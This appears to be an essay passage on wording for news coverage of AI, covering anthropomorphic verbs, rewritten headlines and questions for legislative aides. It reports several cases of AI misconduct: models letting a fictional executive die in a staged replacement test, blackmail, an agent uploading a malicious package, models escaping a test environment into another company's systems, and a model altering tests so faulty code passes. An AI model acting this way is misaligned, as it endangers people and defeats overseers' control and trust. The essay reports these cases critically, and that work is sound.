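Some critics want much stricter wording than the AP does. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and Inie replace "ask" and "say" with verbs such as "input" and "output". They call a chatbot a "conversation simulator" and an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They admit that some of their versions are longer and clunky, but think writers benefit from stopping to consider what the technology actually does.

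Some of the substitutions are better. "The students used ChatGPT" is more accurate than "ChatGPT assisted students", which assumes that it helped. Others lose information. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output", which covers both a rude joke and an invented court case. A lawyer about to cite the case needs to know that it doesn't exist. "The reply cited a case that does not exist" avoids the psychological term and is more precise than either phrase.

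Names complicate any strict rule. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, Mignon Fogarty, who hosts the podcast *Grammar Girl*, advises writers not to give AI a human name, but Anthropic has already named its chatbot Claude. Bender and Inie suggest "Anthropic's conversation simulator". "Anthropic's Claude" is shorter and identifies both the product and the company responsible for it.

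Agents are harder to describe this way. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 systems installed. Reporting that it had "output text" would be true of every step but leave out the harm. Attributing such actions to people, as Bender and Inie recommend, could also mislead, because nobody at Anthropic had decided to upload the package.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object to a headline reporting that ChatGPT had encouraged a suicidal man to isolate himself from friends and family, because they think it suggests that the program acted intentionally. Yet in the same article they write that chatbots' outputs have "encouraged unsafe behavior". That use of the verb is right, since a text can encourage something regardless of what produced it. A headline about "outputs concerning isolation" would mainly spare OpenAI embarrassment. Their rule of describing what the outputs do is good, and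 to follow it the headline only needed to make clear that ChatGPT is OpenAI's product.

EPIC also ties human-like language to what it sees as exaggerated claims by AI companies, such as the claim that language models can act as agents "in a meaningful way". Six months later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. An editor can adopt EPIC's wording without accepting its estimate of what the technology can do.

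In *These Things Are Computers* (2026), an essay in The New York Times, Leif Weatherby criticizes researchers who write that models "cheat". He argues that such language starts in the laboratories, spreads to headlines and policy recommendations, and makes it harder to regulate AI rationally. But he doesn't consider every human metaphor harmful, and he acknowledges that models keep doing things that might count as crimes in other circumstances. Regulators need to know exactly what those things are, and they learn more from "the model changed the test so that its faulty code would pass" than from "the model cheated", and much more than from "the model produced an unexpected result".

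Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* identifies "lie", "scheme" and "want" as verbs that headlines borrow from science fiction, and recommends more operational language. Reporters can still use verbs for what an agent observably did, such as "sent", "deleted" and "uploaded", and can use "threatened" because anyone can find the threat in the text. "Lied" needs evidence that the model internally represented the truth while its output contradicted it, and "wanted" needs the kind of controlled test that Summerfield and colleagues propose. Without that evidence, "gave a false account" and "did" are safer, and neither makes the conduct sound harmless.

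### Two headlines rewritten

Reuters' first headline on the Grok images was "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'". It presents the chatbot as a spokesman and an unconfirmed cause as an explanation. It also takes its description of the images from Grok's own reply, and "minimal clothing" is a mild term for sexualized pictures of children. With the facts available on 2 January 2026, the story could have begun like this:

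> **Musk's Grok posted sexualized image of children; xAI offers no explanation**
>
> Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted a sexualized image of two young girls on 28 December in response to a user. xAI has not explained how this happened or announced any change to the product. When Reuters asked for comment, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

The new headline is one word shorter than the original, so the usual complaint that careful wording takes too much space doesn't apply here. Grok is still the subject of a verb, because the account did post the image and did so automatically. The replies about "lapses" can wait for the second paragraph:

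> When users raised the issue, Grok generated automated replies about "lapses in safeguards" and an urgent fix. Nobody at xAI has confirmed either.

An editor could reasonably cut that paragraph, as Reuters cut Grok's statements from a later version. The argument for keeping it is that many people had already seen the replies on X and might have believed them. When xAI announced its "technological measures" twelve days later, the right attribution would have been "xAI says", and the next step to test whether the measures worked.

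The second example is "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", one of the headlines that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji collected. It fits the emergency-alert version of Anthropic's blackmail test. "You" turns a fictional executive into the reader, "might" turns a test result into a forecast, and "to save itself" supplies a motive. A more accurate version would be:

> **In staged test, most AI models canceled fictional executive's emergency alert**
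>
> Most of the AI models Anthropic tested let a fictional executive die by canceling an emergency alert. The researchers had written a scenario in which the model faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived", and the result does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

This headline is three words longer than the original and will probably attract fewer readers. It still includes the alarming finding that most of the models took an action that would have killed somebody if the setting had been real. The rest of the story should give the rate and number of runs for each model, so that readers can see whether the results differ greatly between companies.

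Another headline on EPIC's list, "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail," needs much less correction. It names the company and describes only an ability, which the test did demonstrate. Adding "in staged test" would be enough.

### Questions for a legislative aide

An aide who finds a chatbot quoted in a news story, a constituent's letter or a draft speech usually can't redo the reporting, but can ask a few questions to judge how far to rely on the quotation.

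- **What are we using it to prove?** A quotation may be good evidence of what a product tells voters and worthless as evidence of what its maker plans.
- **Did a person at the company write or approve these words?** If so, the aide should be able to find a name, a press release or a filing. A post from the chatbot's account isn't enough.
- **What did the user type, and what came before it?** If the story doesn't give the prompt, the aide should ask the reporter for it.
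- **Which product and version was it, and on what date?** The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" gave none of these details for its examples.
- **How many times did anyone try, and what were the other answers?** "We don't know" is a reason to write "in one reply".
- **Did this happen in a test or in the world?** If it was a test, the aide should find out who designed it, which parts were fictional and whether the system had other options.
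- **Who holds the records?** A committee can often ask a company for logs, instructions and internal reviews that a reporter could not get. A chatbot's account of its own failure is a reason to request them.
- **Does the original source contain what we are about to attribute to it?** Missouri's letter to Microsoft about Copilot fails this test.
- **Would we still make the argument without the quotation?** If so, the better evidence should go first. If not, the aide should find out whether anyone can confirm the quotation before a member reads it into the record.
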